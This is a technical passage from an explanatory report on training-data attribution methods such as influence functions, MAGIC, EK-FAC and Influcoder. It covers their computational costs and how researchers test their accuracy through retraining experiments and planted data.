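Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation*, identified two faults in the original representer point method. It has to retrain the last layer with a penalty on large weights, so it explains a slightly different model, and changing the strength of the penalty changed the list of training examples. It also produced nearly the same list for every input that the model put in the same class. In their illustration, four different pictures had the same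 three training images in the same order. A bank using this method might show the same past applicants to everyone it refused. Sui and colleagues' replacement avoids the extra retraining but again uses an inverse Hessian, for the last layer. In their tests, it produced a different list for each picture.

A logistic regression such as the loan model has only one layer, so limiting the calculation to the last layer loses nothing. In a deep network the earlier layers matter too, and Choe and colleagues cite research showing that a subset of layers doesn't capture a training example's overall influence.

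With language models, developers more often restrict the calculation to adapters, which are small tables of extra weights trained while the original model stays unchanged. Developers usually use them for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. A typical adapter for the layer with 17 million weights might have 65,536. LESS, from 2024, compares the query's gradient with the direction in which each training example would move the adapter weights. DataInf, from the same period, uses a shortcut formula for the inverse Hessian of the adapters. Both methods can explain only what the model learned in fine-tuning. If a chatbot picked up a false claim during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, neither method can trace the claim to its source.

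### Retraining many models, or retracing one run

Datamodels, introduced in 2022, use retraining instead of gradients. A researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records each model's output on the query, and fits a formula that predicts the output from which examples were in the subset. The same retrained models can be used for every query, and the formula reflects how real training runs behave. But it describes models trained this way in general, not the particular model whose output is being explained. Chang and colleagues rule the approach out for pretraining because even one run takes a lot of computation. AirRep, a 2025 successor, collects results from thousands of small training runs and trains a text-comparison model to predict them.

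Unrolling methods instead differentiate through the actual training run. They treat training as one long calculation from the starting parameters to the final ones, give each example an adjustable weight, and work backward from the last step to find how the loss on the query changes with each weight. MAGIC, from 2025, computes these derivatives exactly, without inverting a Hessian or needing the model to have reached a minimum. The derivatives still only estimate the effect of deleting an example, because they measure the effect of a slight change in its weight.

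MAGIC needs the model's state at every step, but storing all of these states would take far too much space. The original version saves a few and recomputes the rest. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that saves more states and recomputes less. For a run of 10,000 steps, it would keep on the order of 100 states instead of about a dozen. SOURCE, from 2024, is a less demanding approximation that divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each.

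These methods need access to the training run. Someone who has downloaded only the final parameters of a model such as Llama can apply the methods to their own fine-tuning but not to the original training.

In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on a deliberately tiny task: 64 queries and 512 training passages of 128 tokens each. They used a B200, a recent GPU with 183 gigabytes of memory, and allowed one terabyte of disk space. The times exclude training.

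| Method and software | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | OLMo 3 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, Bergson | 21 minutes | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE, Bergson | 14 minutes | 7.8 hours | out of disk space |
| EK-FAC, Bergson | 171 seconds | 76 minutes | out of memory |
| EK-FAC, dattri-LLM | 17 seconds | 7 minutes | 57 minutes |
| EK-FAC on compressed gradients, dattri-LLM | 15 seconds | 50 seconds | 126 seconds |
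| TrackStar, Bergson | 34 seconds | 289 seconds | 368 seconds |
| AdamW-influence on selected entries, dattri-LLM | 10 seconds | 51 seconds | 73 seconds |

AdamW-influence, a 2026 method, also follows the training run and accounts for how the AdamW training algorithm rescales each update. The version in the table keeps ten random selections of 512 gradient entries per layer and averages the resulting scores. On GPT-2, full unrolling agreed best with actual retraining, so the methods in the table that need less computation lose some accuracy. The gap between the two EK-FAC rows for the same model shows that much also depends on the software.

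### What the 2026 libraries can handle

Bergson and dattri-LLM are free software libraries that let developers run many of these methods without programming them. Bergson can save gradients for later queries, or it can compute each one, score it against a fixed set of queries and discard it. Discarding gradients needs little disk space and no compression, but each new query then requires another pass over the data. Bergson can also record gradients while a model trains, which Quirke and colleagues estimate makes training 17% slower. On a single machine with eight A100s, it could handle models with up to 72 billion parameters using gradient similarity and up to 14 billion using EK-FAC.

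Part of dattri-LLM's speed comes from choosing how to represent each gradient. It can store a layer's gradient as a full table or as the inputs and output gradients used to build that table. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the second form is smaller when a passage has fewer than 2,048 tokens. For each layer and operation, dattri-LLM estimates which form needs less arithmetic. Apart from rounding error, the choice doesn't affect the scores.

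On four H200 GPUs, Liu and colleagues ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters. With compressed gradients, EK-FAC processed 5.6 passages per second, each 512 tokens long. At that rate, a billion tokens would take about four days. They report that the dattri-LLM library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library. The comparison is somewhat uneven because one competitor, Kronfluence, ran without the projection that dattri-LLM used to shorten its gradients.

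### Scoring without a gradient for every training example

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes gradients for a sample of the data, then trains a small text model, called an encoder, to imitate the resulting scores. The encoder turns each text into a short list of numbers. Training adjusts it until the similarity between two texts' lists matches the similarity between their adapter gradients. The encoder can then score any passage without running the large model. The smallest encoder has 68 million parameters and saves 512 numbers per passage.

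With a 4-billion-parameter language model as the target, Influcoder was 35 times as fast as LoGra. It was 18 times as fast as LoGra run on a smaller model of the same family, and it made up for its setup time relative to that version after about 25,000 passages. In a search for toxic examples among 10,000 passages, Influcoder took 126 seconds plus 247 seconds of setup, while LESS took 4,801 seconds and DataInf took 5,037.

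The scores approximate gradient similarity, which already leaves out the Hessian. Kachler and colleagues also report that performance drops significantly on kinds of data that were not in the encoder's training set. This matters for a public service, where people may ask about anything. The encoder would still return a ranked list for a question unlike its training data, and nothing in the list would show that the ranking was unreliable.

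The influence formula gives the same score if the query and the training example swap places. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry to estimate a passage's influence on an output by training the model a little on the output and measuring how the loss on the passage changes. The researchers train one copy of the model for ten steps to make the output more likely and another copy for ten steps to make it less likely. They then compute the loss of every training passage under both copies and rank the passages by the size of the difference.

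Computing a loss takes less compute than computing a gradient, and the method stores no gradients of the training passages. But each query produces its own pair of models, and the entire training set must be run through both. Ranking by the size of the difference also discards the sign, so the ranking doesn't distinguish helpful passages from harmful ones. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-type models trained on at most 230 million tokens, far fewer than a commercial chatbot is trained on.

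### Who can afford an explanation

What a single explanation costs depends on how much of the work earlier queries have already paid for.

| Method | Once per model | For each query or batch of queries |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Fit the approximate Hessian | Compute a gradient for every candidate passage |
| LoGra, TrackStar | Compute, compress and save all training gradients | Compute the query's gradient and compare it with the saved ones |
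| Datamodels | Train many models | Run the query through all of them and fit a formula |
| MAGIC | Save states from the training run | Differentiate back through the whole run |
| Influcoder | Train the encoder and process all passages | Process the query and compare |
| Bidirectional gradient method | Estimate the curvature for each parameter | Adjust two copies of the model and compute every passage's loss under both |

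The bank in the loan example needs none of these methods, because its model is small enough for exact leave-one-out retraining.

Scoring a chatbot's full training data would cost far more. Choe and colleagues give the size of Llama 3's training data as 15 trillion tokens, 15,000 times the amount they scored. If their measurements scaled in proportion, the compressed gradients would fill about 52 petabytes and cost around $1,600 an hour to store. Comparing 256 queries with all of them would cost about $105,000, or roughly $400 per query. Comparing only four would still cost about $80,000, because the program has to read the same gradients. Newer hardware and software will lower these figures. Bergson also supports approximate search, which avoids comparing the query with every saved gradient but can miss some influential passages. Exact text matching is far cheaper, but it measures shared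 wording rather than influence.

Someone who wants to know why a chatbot gave a particular answer cannot run the calculation alone, even with enough money, because it requires both the model's parameters and its training data. Llama 3's parameters can be downloaded, but Choe and colleagues could only suppose that most of the web text they scored was part of its training data. In practice the request has to go to the developer, who can hold it until enough others arrive to fill a batch, or search a small selection of the data immediately. The smaller search returns the most influential passages in that selection, but it may miss more influential ones in the rest of the data.

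## Retraining tests: do the scores predict what removing data does?

An influence score is a prediction that anyone with the training data and enough computing power can check by retraining the model.

### How a retraining test works

Researchers score the training examples for a query, remove or reweight some of them, retrain the model, and measure how much the loss on the query has changed. One comparison proves little, so they repeat this with many examples, or many groups of examples, and calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A correlation of 1 means the two agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Pearson's correlation uses the sizes of the changes, while Spearman's uses only their order.

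The usual measure for groups is the linear datamodeling score. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it by drawing many random subsets of the training data, all of the same size. For each subset $S$, they predict the effect of removal by adding up the scores of its members, then retrain without the subset and measure the actual effect. The linear datamodeling score for a query is the Spearman correlation $\rho$ between the two across all the subsets:

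$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\sum_{z\in S}\text{score}(z,q),\;\; L(q;\theta_{-S})-L(q;\theta)\Big)$$

Researchers usually report the average over many queries. Here is a miniature version with the five past applicants from the loan table and invented retraining results:

| Removed | Predicted change in loss | Actual change in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and E | −0.012 | −0.015 | 1 | 1 |
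| A and C | +0.004 | +0.010 | 2 | 3 |
| B and D | +0.014 | +0.008 | 3 | 2 |
| A and B | +0.021 | +0.045 | 4 | 4 |

Only the middle two pairs are out of order, so the score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if every prediction were ten times too small. A real test needs far more subsets. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) used 300 retrained models in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*.

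Chen and colleagues also show that if the effects of individual examples add up, the linear datamodeling score roughly equals the correlation between estimated and exact influence across all training examples. A method could therefore score well by getting thousands of examples roughly right, yet still put the wrong five at the top of the list that a user sees.

A good result in a retraining test is evidence of cause and effect, but only for the change that the researcher made. A method that accurately predicts the effect of removing a random 1% of the data may not do so for removing one record, or every record from one source. The test also doesn't show whether people understand the scores. Even if retraining confirmed that photographs of dogs helped Koh and Liang's network to recognise a fish, a person who saw those photographs might still learn nothing about the network.

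### Chance differences between training runs

Because training usually involves chance, no prediction can match every retrained model. If $f$ is the loss on the query after retraining and $\hat f$ is the prediction, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error like this:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathbb{E}\big[(f-\mathbb{E}[f])^2\big]$$

A better attribution method can bring the prediction closer to the average retrained model, which reduces the first term. It cannot reduce the last term, the spread of the retrained models around their average, because the data did not cause that spread.

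That spread can easily hide the effect of one example. Suppose the bank replaced its loan model with a neural network whose loss on the woman's application varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two runs on identical data would typically differ by about 0.07, nearly six times the effect of removing applicant A. To reduce the chance variation to half of A's effect, the bank would have to average about 140 runs with A and 140 without.

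Averaging shows how a new model from the same training procedure would typically behave without the record. Ilyas and Engstrom prefer to fix the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that only the data differ between runs. This shows how removing the record would change one particular model, which is closer to what a refused applicant wants to know. But the result may depend on the random choices that produced that model.

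A record can also affect predictions without changing their average. Suppose that with a certain record in the data, every run puts the woman's probability of "decline" at 70%, while without it half the runs put it at 50% and half at 90%. The average is 70% either way, but her result varies between runs only when the record is missing. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore define influence as a change in the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. In a small artificial regression task, they found that different examples had the largest effects on the average prediction and on the distribution. Removing the example that most affected the distribution shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. The researchers then searched a set of handwritten digits for images that affect the spread much more than the average, and retraining confirmed the predicted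 changes.

They also prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate these distributional effects after long training, even if the loss has many minima. This gives a theoretical reason why the formula might be useful for neural networks.

### From a close match to a dispute

In 2017 Koh and Liang tested the formula on a logistic regression that recognised handwritten digits, with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. They chose a test image that the model got wrong and the 500 training images with the largest scores for it, positive or negative. Removing each training image separately and retraining changed the loss on the test image by almost exactly the predicted amount. They then tested a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not reached a minimum. For its 100 most influential images, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation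 of 0.86.

For the neural network, they removed the image and continued training from the finished parameter values instead of starting again from the initial ones. This took 30,000 steps, compared with 500,000 for the original run. Researchers call this a warm start, and training from the beginning a cold start. A warm start tends to keep the new model near the old one, where the formula is most likely to be accurate.

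Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, extended the test to larger networks, also with warm starts. They began with Iris, a dataset of measurements from 150 flowers, and a network small enough that they could calculate its Hessian exactly. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 when they trained the network with a penalty on large weights and 0.51 without it. In another test, widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

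They then moved on to image classifiers, trained either on handwritten digits or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time. The table gives the Spearman correlations for networks trained with the penalty, in roughly increasing order of depth:

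| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each figure comes from one query and 40 training images. With so few images, two unrelated sets of numbers can easily have a correlation of 0.3, so the table is evidence of a general decline, but differences between neighbouring rows may be due to chance. The correlation also varied with the query, from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images on the small network. The scores were more accurate for the most influential training images than for those further down the ranking, so the errors are somewhat less of a problem for an explanation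 that shows only the top of the list.

The worst results came from ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, where the correlations for two test photographs were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues also found that when they trained the original network for two more passes without removing anything, the loss on one of the test photographs fell by 0.679. Extra training alone could therefore outweigh the effect of deleting one photograph out of 1.2 million, so the low correlations may be due as much to flaws in the retraining test as to flaws in the scores.

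Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of width or depth, and they attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing. They also criticise how researchers test the scores. In one of their examples, the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones on Iris but were far off on handwritten digits, yet the Spearman correlation was about 0.85 in both cases. When they retrained the digit network from its finished parameters, the loss on the test image fluctuated instead of settling, which suggests that the network had left the minimum that the formula describes.

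These criticisms weaken the claim that network size alone made the estimates on Iris inaccurate, but they don't show that the scores are reliable for large networks. In Epifano and colleagues' own tests on digits and CIFAR-10, only the smallest network had a significant correlation. They conclude that, because the tests are flawed, there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate. The same flaws mean that these tests can't establish that the explanations are accurate.

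### The question that the damped formula answers

About six months before that reply, Bae and colleagues had measured where the disagreement comes from. They moved from full retraining to the influence estimate in five steps, and at each step recorded how much the network's outputs changed:

- start from the finished parameters instead of the initial ones;
- add the penalty on moving away from those parameters, which is the effect of damping;
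- cancel the effect of the extra training;
- replace the curves with straight lines;
- replace the exact inverse Hessian with an approximate one.

For logistic regression, all five changes were small. In the neural networks, the starting point, the damping and the extra training accounted for most of the gap, while the linear approximations and the approximate inverse usually contributed less than a tenth as much. In a small language model, the extra training mattered most.

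Bae and colleagues argue that the three large changes alter the question, and that only the two small ones are errors in the answer. They call the altered question the proximal Bregman response function. In plain words, it describes what happens if someone takes the finished model and adjusts it to fit one training example less well, while keeping its predictions on the training data and its parameters close to what they were. In symbols, it is the $\theta'$ that minimises

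$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i(\theta',\theta)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}L(z;\theta')\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the prediction on training example $i$ has moved from the finished model's prediction. With the usual losses, using $D_i$ has the same effect as replacing the true labels with the finished model's predictions. The finished model therefore counts as fully trained, even if the developer stopped training early.

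In the one-parameter model that stopped early at $\theta=5$, resuming training without the record 2 lowers $\theta$ to 4.67. Without damping, the proximal Bregman response to removing that record is $\theta=6$, and the influence formula gives 5.75. The formula roughly matches the response function but predicts an increase in $\theta$, whereas ordinary retraining lowers it.

Something similar happened in real networks. Bae and colleagues deleted random handwritten digits from the training data, one at a time, and compared the estimated changes in test loss with three references. The table gives the Spearman correlations:

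| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hidden-layer network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The last column shows that the scores mostly match the response function. Whether that makes them useful as an explanation depends on what the reader wants to know. Bae and colleagues point out that tasks such as finding mislabelled examples don't require a prediction of retraining. The refused applicant does need one to learn what the bank's model would have decided without applicant A's record. The response function can't provide it, because it stays close to the finished model's predictions, including any effect A's record had on them.

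The response function has since become a standard itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a way to define influence without the original formula's unrealistic assumptions. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026), a paper on the influence of groups of training examples, measures accuracy against it instead of against retraining. Readers who see a method called "accurate" therefore need to check whether its developers compared it with retraining or with the response function.

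### Near-exact predictions and their conditions

MAGIC, which differentiates through the actual training run, predicts the effects of retraining. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the CIFAR-10 training data and retrained an image classifier, keeping the random choices in training fixed. MAGIC's linear datamodeling score was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. In a test on adapters for Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes accurately. Part of its lead may come from the design of the test, because TRAK, one of the other methods, averages over several models and so estimates typical behaviour instead of one model's.

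These results hold only under certain conditions:

- **Fixed randomness.** The retrained model must use the same starting parameters and the same order of examples as the original.
- **Small removals.** MAGIC extends a straight line from the existing model, so its accuracy falls as the removed share grows towards 20%.
- **Smooth training.** Doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect, but many standard training procedures don't behave this way. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, although the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

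Each query also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

Chen and colleagues, who include one of MAGIC's two developers, repeated the image test with ten random seeds. MAGIC scored 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. On a small language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from simple stories, it scored above 0.99 at both removal levels. The fine-tuning used little data, so this result may not carry over to pretraining.

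Chen and colleagues also tried to score 500 queries with only 100 passes back through training. The best linear datamodeling score fell to 0.45 for the images and 0.55 for the stories. On the images, the method with the lowest total error relative to MAGIC's scores had a linear datamodeling score of only 0.34. Total error depends mostly on the queries with the largest scores, whereas the linear datamodeling score weights every query equally. A developer's choice between methods can therefore depend on the measure of accuracy.

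Other methods follow the training run less exactly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, studied where their errors come from. They tested a narrower intervention than removal from the dataset, leaving an example out of a single training step and keeping the rest of the run unchanged. The largest error that they could correct came from the training algorithm. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient steps, although developers usually train with AdamW. AdamW-influence, which corrects this mismatch, raised the Spearman correlation in every setting:

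| Model and data | Learning rate | Assuming plain steps | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Image network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

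The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Larger steps make the straight-line approximation worse, and the errors build up over later steps, so scores for examples from early in training are the least reliable. The same method can be fairly accurate for one model and nearly useless for another, depending on a setting that the reader of an explanation never sees. Deng and colleagues also derived a way to estimate the error for each example without retraining. These estimates correlated at 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the errors, which is accurate enough to help a developer screen out doubtful scores.

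### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting examples in language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) reach a mostly negative answer in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. They fine-tuned adapters for two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and checked whether gradient similarity, LiSSA and DataInf ranked the expected training examples first. In one test, they mixed 20 harmful requests and answers with 230 harmless examples. Fine-tuning on the mixture raised Llama 2's rate of harmful responses from 0.24% to about 90%, while fine-tuning on harmless examples alone raised it only to 0.48%.

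The harmful examples had clearly caused the change, but the influence methods did not find them. For Llama 2, the best of the three ranked a harmful example first only 7.3% of the time, slightly less than the 8% expected by chance. When the model gave instructions for insider trading, DataInf's top result was a text about recycling paper. A simple comparison of the model's internal representations picked out a harmful example 97.7% of the time. The influence methods did much better at matching arithmetic problems to others of the same type, with 94% to 99% accuracy.

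Li and colleagues blame errors in the approximate inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged and, most fundamentally, the definition of influence, since a change in the parameters need not change how the model behaves. Redundancy among the 20 harmful examples may be another reason. The fine-tuning runs show their combined effect, but deleting one might change almost nothing while the other 19 remain, as with the two farm loans, so even an exact leave-one-out score could be low. A low score for this reason would not make the recycling text a better explanation of the insider-trading answer.

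In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of changing the same influential examples. They studied whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Using EK-FAC, they ranked the fine-tuning data of four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and selected the top and bottom 2.5% of examples. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. Every run started from the same base model and used the same data order.

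Deleting or doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction, and other weights did not help. Rewriting their answers worked far better: the model declined more often when the new answers declined the question, and less often when they attempted an answer. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

A second experiment, on whether the largest of the four models refuses harmful requests, followed the same pattern. Before any change, the model scored 0.937 on WildGuard, one of the safety tests, where higher is safer. After each change, it scored as follows:

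| Change | Helpful examples | Harmful examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.947 | 0.932 | 0.921 |
| Double the weight | 0.924 | 0.935 | 0.935 |
| Rewrite the answers as refusals | 0.952 | 0.947 | 0.917 |
| Rewrite the answers to encourage compliance | 0.514 | 0.657 | 0.677 |

An example is "helpful" here if the formula predicts that it makes refusals more likely. Deleting the helpful examples raised the score and doubling their weight lowered it, the opposite of what the formula predicted, though differences this small may be due to chance. Rewriting the same examples to encourage compliance cut the score almost in half. Rewriting them as refusals made the model much more likely to refuse harmless requests on another test.

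Luo and colleagues stress that rewriting an example's answer does not test the formula's prediction, because the new answer changes the example's gradient. In the first experiment, both ends of the ranking contained many unanswerable questions. The size of a score may therefore indicate which examples are relevant more reliably than its sign predicts the effect of deleting them.

One of the helpful examples was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the training answer declined to give. A developer who finds this example near the top of a list has some reason to think that it affects how the model treats unanswerable questions, and that rewriting it and similar examples would change the model's behaviour. But the deletion results don't support telling a user that the model would have answered if that example had been missing.

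## Tests with known data: do the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned from?

Retraining tests compare predicted and actual effects, but someone reading an explanation sees a handful of training examples and wants to know whether the model learned its answer from them. To test this, researchers need to know in advance which examples the model learned from. Some add data, such as an invented fact that appears nowhere else, while others train a second model without any of the relevant sentences. They then confirm that the model learned from the data, score the training set, and count how many of the known examples rank near the top. In the hospital example, Koh and Liang likewise knew which four children's records led to the errors, because they had deleted the other 20 themselves.

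Tests with known data must confirm that the model learned from that data. If the model never learned a planted fact, or had already learned it from other data, a method that ranks the planted sentences low may be right.

### Finding wrong labels

The first planted errors were wrong labels. Koh and Liang took 4,147 emails marked as spam or not spam, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and trained a logistic regression on the words. They then simulated a person checking the emails one by one and correcting any wrong label. The order of checking came from each email's influence on the model's loss on that same email, so the test needed no separate query. In a logistic regression, this self-influence is

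$$\text{score}(z,z)\approx\frac{1}{n}\;e^2\;x^\top H^{-1}x$$

where $e$ is the model's error on the email and $x$ is the list of its words. The last part, $x^\top H^{-1}x$, is large when the email is unlike the others. Over 40 repetitions, this order found the flipped labels sooner than starting with the emails that had the highest loss, which takes only the error into account.

More recent results depend heavily on the data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of the wrong labels in a set of handwritten digits, with under 1% false alarms. On chest X-rays, wrongly labelled images still had higher scores on average, but their scores overlapped much more with those of correctly labelled images. Self-influence can help a developer clean a dataset, but it doesn't show which records affected a particular decision.

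### Tracing planted facts

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, set a task closer to explanation. They fine-tuned mT5, a language model from Google, on Wikipedia sentences with a name blanked out. They used facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards as queries. For each query, a good method should rank the sentences that state the fact highest.

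Each method's score was the average of 100 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so a method that always ranked that sentence second would score 50. Keyword search scored 77.6. TracIn, the gradient method, scored 48.6 on the fine-tuned model, and the best combination of model-based methods scored 67.7. The model-based methods scored lower even though they only had to rank a short list of candidates that always included the correct sentences.

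TracIn scored higher, at 62.4, when it used checkpoints from before fine-tuning. The model still got these facts wrong then, so part of TracIn's success probably came from similarity between texts and had little to do with where the model learned the fact.

Akyürek and colleagues saw two reasons why tests on real facts favour keyword search. The query and the right sentences share names, and mT5's pretraining data already included Wikipedia, so fine-tuning may have added little for a gradient method to detect. They therefore invented 5,000 entities, each with several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and varied the wording of the facts. On this data, TracIn scored 100 and keyword search scored 87.7. Nearly all of TracIn's top ten examples stated the right fact, compared with about half for keyword search.

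Because the best-performing method can change with the test, later benchmarks control the wording more closely. *DATE-LM* paraphrases facts to reduce shared words. In another of its tasks, the researchers hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. Attribution methods became much worse at finding the unsafe examples when the harmless data included safe refusals of similar requests.

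In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed one property of the data at a time. They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value. If $N$ documents state a fact, recall is the share of them that an attribution method ranks in its top $N$. As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that copied the wording of the queries but described an irrelevant function reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. Keyword search still performed well because each function had a unique name.

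Falling recall does not by itself prove that the scores are wrong, because each of 50 redundant documents may matter little, as with the two farm loans. But Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two choices in the calculation. One is the loss. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the next token of a training document, the gradient of the usual loss is

$$\nabla\big(-\log p\big)=(1-p)\;\nabla\Big(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big)$$

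The factor $1-p$ shrinks the contribution of anything the model has learned well almost to zero. Suppose the model predicts the function's value in a training document with 99% confidence and a filler word with 20%. The factor is 0.01 for the value and 0.80 for the filler word, so the filler word can dominate the document's score. Slightly changing one document's weight hardly affects a fact that the model has memorised, although deleting every document that states the fact might remove it from the model.

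The other choice is to average over all the tokens in a document, most of which have nothing to do with the fact. Yu and colleagues removed the factor $1-p$ by switching to the negative log-odds, the loss on the right-hand side of the equation, and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In a test with 50 documents per fact and misleading documents mixed in, the recall of plain gradient similarity changed as follows:

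| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across six methods and all the datasets, the two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

The derivation of influence functions uses the model's training loss, so the new scores no longer follow from it. Yu and colleagues therefore also checked the scores by retraining, using the real facts from 2022. Removing the sentences that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy on the facts by 40% when TRAK used the new loss and by 8% when it used the old one. For EK-FAC, the new loss and the restriction to the top ten tokens together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference in this test, and a developer without planted facts has no obvious way to decide how many to keep. All the answers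 in the planted tests were a single token long, much shorter than a chatbot's.

### Models trained with and without the target data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested attribution in pretraining instead of fine-tuning, so the relevant sentences were scattered through the corpus. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, mostly from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. For each of four grammatical patterns, they trained a second model on the same corpus without the sentences containing that pattern. They did the same for facts, using both Common Corpus and Wikipedia.

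Each grammatical query was a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect. The researchers kept the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong, because the full model probably learned the relevant grammar from the removed sentences. They ranked 5 million training sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Subtracting one influence score from the other should cancel out the effect of whatever the two sentences have in common.

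The table gives the results for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The last three columns show the percentage of the top ten sentences that contained the pattern.

| Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy with and without the data | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1%, 91.3% | 76.7 | 77.8 | 85.5 |
| I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0%, 54.0% | 34.5 | 45.2 | 50.9 |
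| Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7%, 44.5% | 37.1 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0%, 49.9% | 11.9 | 20.1 | 30.3 |

A top-ranked sentence counted as a hit if it mentioned both entities in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. At most 35% of top-ranked sentences were hits for the Common Corpus model, and at most 26% for the Wikipedia model. This is still far better than chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus.

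Keyword search found the reflexive pattern ("himself") every time. The researchers had defined that pattern by the words themselves, so searching for the word that differs between the two versions was almost certain to find it. Keyword search matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other two patterns. It also did worse on facts, but the test design put it at a disadvantage. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" differ only in the country, so subtracting one version's score from the other's leaves only a search for "France". Keyword search did substantially better when it ranked sentences by the correct version only.

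A person asking about a chatbot's answer has no matching incorrect version to subtract. For facts and two of the grammatical patterns, ranking by the correct version alone gave similar results. For "himself" and "anymore", the influence methods needed the comparison with an incorrect version, so an ordinary explanation would probably have found fewer of the relevant sentences than the table suggests.

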